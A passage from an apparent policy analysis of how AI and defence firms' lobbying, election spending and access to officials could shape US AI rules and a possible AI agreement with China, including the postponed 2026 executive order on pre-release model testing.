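A criminal law forbids most executive-branch officials from working on a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. The term covers a contract and can cover a rule aimed at one industry, but it doesn't cover a broad policy that affects many different groups. The law exempts the president and vice-president. A separate rule generally bars officials for a year from working on matters that involve a recent employer.

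Obadal promised to stay out of most matters affecting Anduril's finances and to give up his remaining stock, according to Toh and Ayoub. He should therefore have no say in whether the Army buys a particular Anduril drone. He might still help set the Army's general policy on autonomous weapons, which could matter more to Anduril than any one order.

Officials can also get waivers. In 2025 the White House gave Sacks one that let him work on AI policy while keeping some investments. The New York Times later counted 449 holdings with ties to AI, though Sacks denied any conflict of interest. He left the post in late March 2026. A private investor who calls the president on his own behalf does not have to register as a lobbyist.

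However, an official's old job is a poor guide to what they will do. Kratsios helped draft the AI order that Sacks persuaded Trump to postpone in May 2026.

### Registered lobbying

Toh and Ayoub found that Palantir spent $4.4 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Anduril spent $1.7 million. Palantir's spending had roughly doubled since 2020 and Anduril's had roughly tripled, but each sum was only about 0.1 per cent of the company's revenue. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million. Among the AI developers, Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, roughly 14 times as much as OpenAI, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

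Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise, but not which side they take. If Nvidia and Anthropic both reported lobbying on an agreement with China, the filings would not show whether either company opposed it.

Anduril's factories may bring it more influence than its lobbyists do. It has opened plants in Mississippi and Georgia and announced others in Ohio and Rhode Island. Older contractors have long secured support in Congress by spreading production across many districts.

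### Election spending in 2026

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related election spending in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards.

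Leading the Future said it and affiliated groups had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. Federal filings showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger figure included money raised by non-profit advocacy groups and may have included pledges. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each. Other main donors included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and another Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale.

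Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to the rival network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its money on elections, but that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million himself. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the committees that wanted more regulation had spent nearly $28 million, while those that wanted less had spent $22 million.

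In March, Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republicans in House primaries, and all three won (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)). The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York State's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

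AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Stan puts its largest spending on a competitive race at $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

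Committees can inflate their success rates by backing candidates who are almost certain to win, so the writer Molly White looked separately at competitive races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by AI or cryptocurrency committees lost nine of 12 such races decided by the next morning. That count mixes two industries and both camps of AI donors. One of the three wins came in Colorado, where Public First had spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent. Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, one of the three Republicans whom Leading the Future had helped in March, lost to the Democratic incumbent, White reported. Her longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), argues that the cryptocurrency committees' power rested largely on legislators' fear of them, and that the losses had weakened that fear. The same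 reasoning applies to Leading the Future.

The results are weaker evidence about what voters think of AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that most of the losers were Republicans in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI boosters. But if most Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too, supporting AI may have made little difference.

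An agreement with Beijing was not the deciding issue in any of these contests. China did come up in the advertising. For example, a Leading the Future affiliate promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a supporter of technology investment to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune (2026)). The advertisement did not mention AI explicitly.

### The China argument against state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for severe dangers. Andreessen Horowitz, the two donors' venture capital firm, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill. The website warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it judged models by their size and not by how people used them. A year later he signed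 a milder law that required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The American Edge Project, which Meta funded, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the AI race. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China surge ahead. That July the Senate voted 99 to one to reject a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI for years. In December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, which gave the companies' allies some of what the Senate had refused.

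### Who pressed Trump to postpone the AI order

The clearest case of industry figures influencing Trump came in May 2026. On 21 May he planned to sign an order that would have let developers give the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release, so that officials could find weaknesses and prepare defences. Participation was voluntary, and the draft said that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

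Sacks pressed for the postponement. Several news organisations reported that he called Trump that morning without telling the White House staff who had prepared the order. According to *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report, he warned that voluntary reviews could become mandatory in practice, slow innovation and cause the US to lose the AI race to China. Earlier that week he had told officials that he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter review period.

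The evidence about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is much weaker. The Post's sources said that both men had helped persuade Trump not to sign, and Semafor reported the same. Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reported that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg's call. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) placed the conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, early enough to have influenced the decision. But the Post's detailed account put the calls on Thursday afternoon, after the White House had called off the ceremony. If so, the calls may have encouraged Trump to keep the order on hold but cannot have caused the cancellation.

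Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Officials who favoured the order also cited China, arguing that without reviews Beijing could use the new models against the United States. The industry was not united either. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated support for the voluntary system.

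Trump signed an order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. Lennett, in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), called the earlier draft nearly identical, but the opponents had delayed the order and cut the review period for testing from 90 days to 30. Technology companies had reportedly asked for 14.

The cut could greatly reduce what reviewers can do, because some dangers take time to find however many people are looking. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, the government would have had about six models to test at once with 90-day reviews and about two with 30-day reviews. With the shorter reviews, the same staff could have given each model three times as much attention per day, but for only a third as long.

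In August, Sacks again used the China argument, saying that an AI regulator would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that some Chinese AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-made content, are already stricter than American ones. Sacks's argument would be much weaker against an agreement that bound both countries. Opponents of such an agreement would have to argue that China would cheat, so they would probably focus their attacks on verification.

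### What an agreement would need from Congress

The president can open talks, set up an incident channel or make a political promise without a vote in Congress. He can also ease most export controls, because the law leaves the details to the executive branch. Congress can take away some of that freedom, and may do so by adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can defeat one if all 100 vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed in 1997 with 26 votes against it. Eight more would have defeated it, even though the chemical industry lobbied for it. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, with 48 votes for it and 51 against.

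A president can also ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary majorities, as Richard Nixon did with the 1972 limits on missile launchers. Federal law requires either a treaty or legislation for a commitment that limits American weapons in a militarily significant way. A binding limit on autonomous weapons would probably fall under this law, but a spoken promise like the one Scott Bessent described in November would not.

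Political promises are easier to make and abandon than treaties. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it three years later. An AI company that failed to stop such a promise could wait for the next president to abandon it.

Limits on frontier development would be the hardest to put into effect because they would have to bind private companies. A president can pressure the labs through exports and government contracts, but he would almost certainly need a new law to impose a general limit on the pace of AI development. Congress would also have to fund inspectors and give them a right of entry. The chemical weapons treaty took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law opening American factories to inspectors until October 1998, and inspections of those factories began in 2000. The law let the president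 refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

### What would restrain the companies

The government can hurt a supplier that defies it, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic. Palantir and Anduril have more to lose from blacklisting than Anthropic did, because they earn a much larger share of their revenue from the armed forces. If Trump wanted an agreement on military AI, the two companies would take a large risk by campaigning against it in public. They could more safely let sympathetic generals or senators argue against it.

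Companies on opposite sides can also cancel out each other's efforts. Public First, for example, spent more than Leading the Future on Bores. In a dispute over an agreement to limit frontier models, Nvidia and Meta might face opposition from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those three labs might stop supporting the agreement, though, if its details began to favour one of them.

Public opinion would also restrain the companies. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, the non-profit that Eric Schmidt founded, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September 2026 CNN poll in which over 75 per cent had fears and concerns about AI's growth. Days before the cancelled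 ceremony, even Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement asked him to make testing compulsory, Frazier and Rozenshtein reported.

These figures do not show how voters would judge a deal with Beijing. Someone who wants AI rules may distrust China even more than they distrust AI companies. An advertisement attacking a senator for trusting Chinese inspectors might therefore work better than one attacking the senator for regulating AI. But Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million, enough for about four efforts the size of the one that failed in South Carolina.

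### Blocking an agreement or weakening it

A company could avoid most of an agreement's effects without defeating it. It could ask negotiators to raise the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, shorten the time allowed for tests, or keep inspectors away from training code. Few voters would notice such technical changes. Officials would also need the company's help to judge whether its objections were reasonable.

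The companies could also lobby against funding for inspections. Congress sets most agencies' budgets each year, so it could keep an inspection agency open but leave it with too few staff to do the work. In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied the Chemical Weapons Convention's effects on companies, by ending its funding. It never repealed the law that created the office. The closure was part of a wider Republican effort to cut spending, not a company campaign, but it shows that a legislature can end technical oversight just by withholding money.

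The table below shows what each form of détente would need from the American government and how a company could most easily interfere. The last two columns are judgements based on the cases above.

| Form of détente | What it needs | Easiest way to interfere | Exposure to company pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and incident notification | A presidential decision | Report incidents late or describe them vaguely | Low for blocking, moderate for weakening |
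| Bans on particular uses | A presidential promise, and a law if it is to bind companies | Narrow the definition of the banned use | Low |
| Limits on military AI | A promise, or a treaty or law if binding | Accept a loose definition of human control | Moderate |
| Testing, speed limits or a pause | New law, inspectors, yearly funding and the labs' cooperation | Raise thresholds, shorten tests and restrict access | High, mainly for weakening |
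| Easier trade in chips and models | A presidential decision, unless Congress forbids it | Support bills that restrict sales | High, mainly for blocking |

Limits on frontier development are the easiest to weaken because companies could press for changes at every stage. They could influence the definitions during the talks, the inspectors' powers when Congress considers them, and the budget every year after that. The labs that support pacing could do this as easily as Nvidia, and might not see it as opposition. For example, a lab might sincerely believe that 14 days was long enough to test its model.

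An agreement to loosen trade restrictions would be the easiest kind to block outright. Opponents would only need to persuade Congress to keep or tighten the existing restrictions, which many legislators in both parties already want to do. Anthropic has asked for bills that would do this, but they might pass without its help.

The Pentagon has more influence than its suppliers over limits on military AI. If commanders wanted drones that could attack without human approval, US negotiators would probably refuse to give them up, whether or not Anduril asked them to. To block a limit that commanders had accepted, Anduril would have to persuade Congress that it understood the military's needs better than the commanders did.
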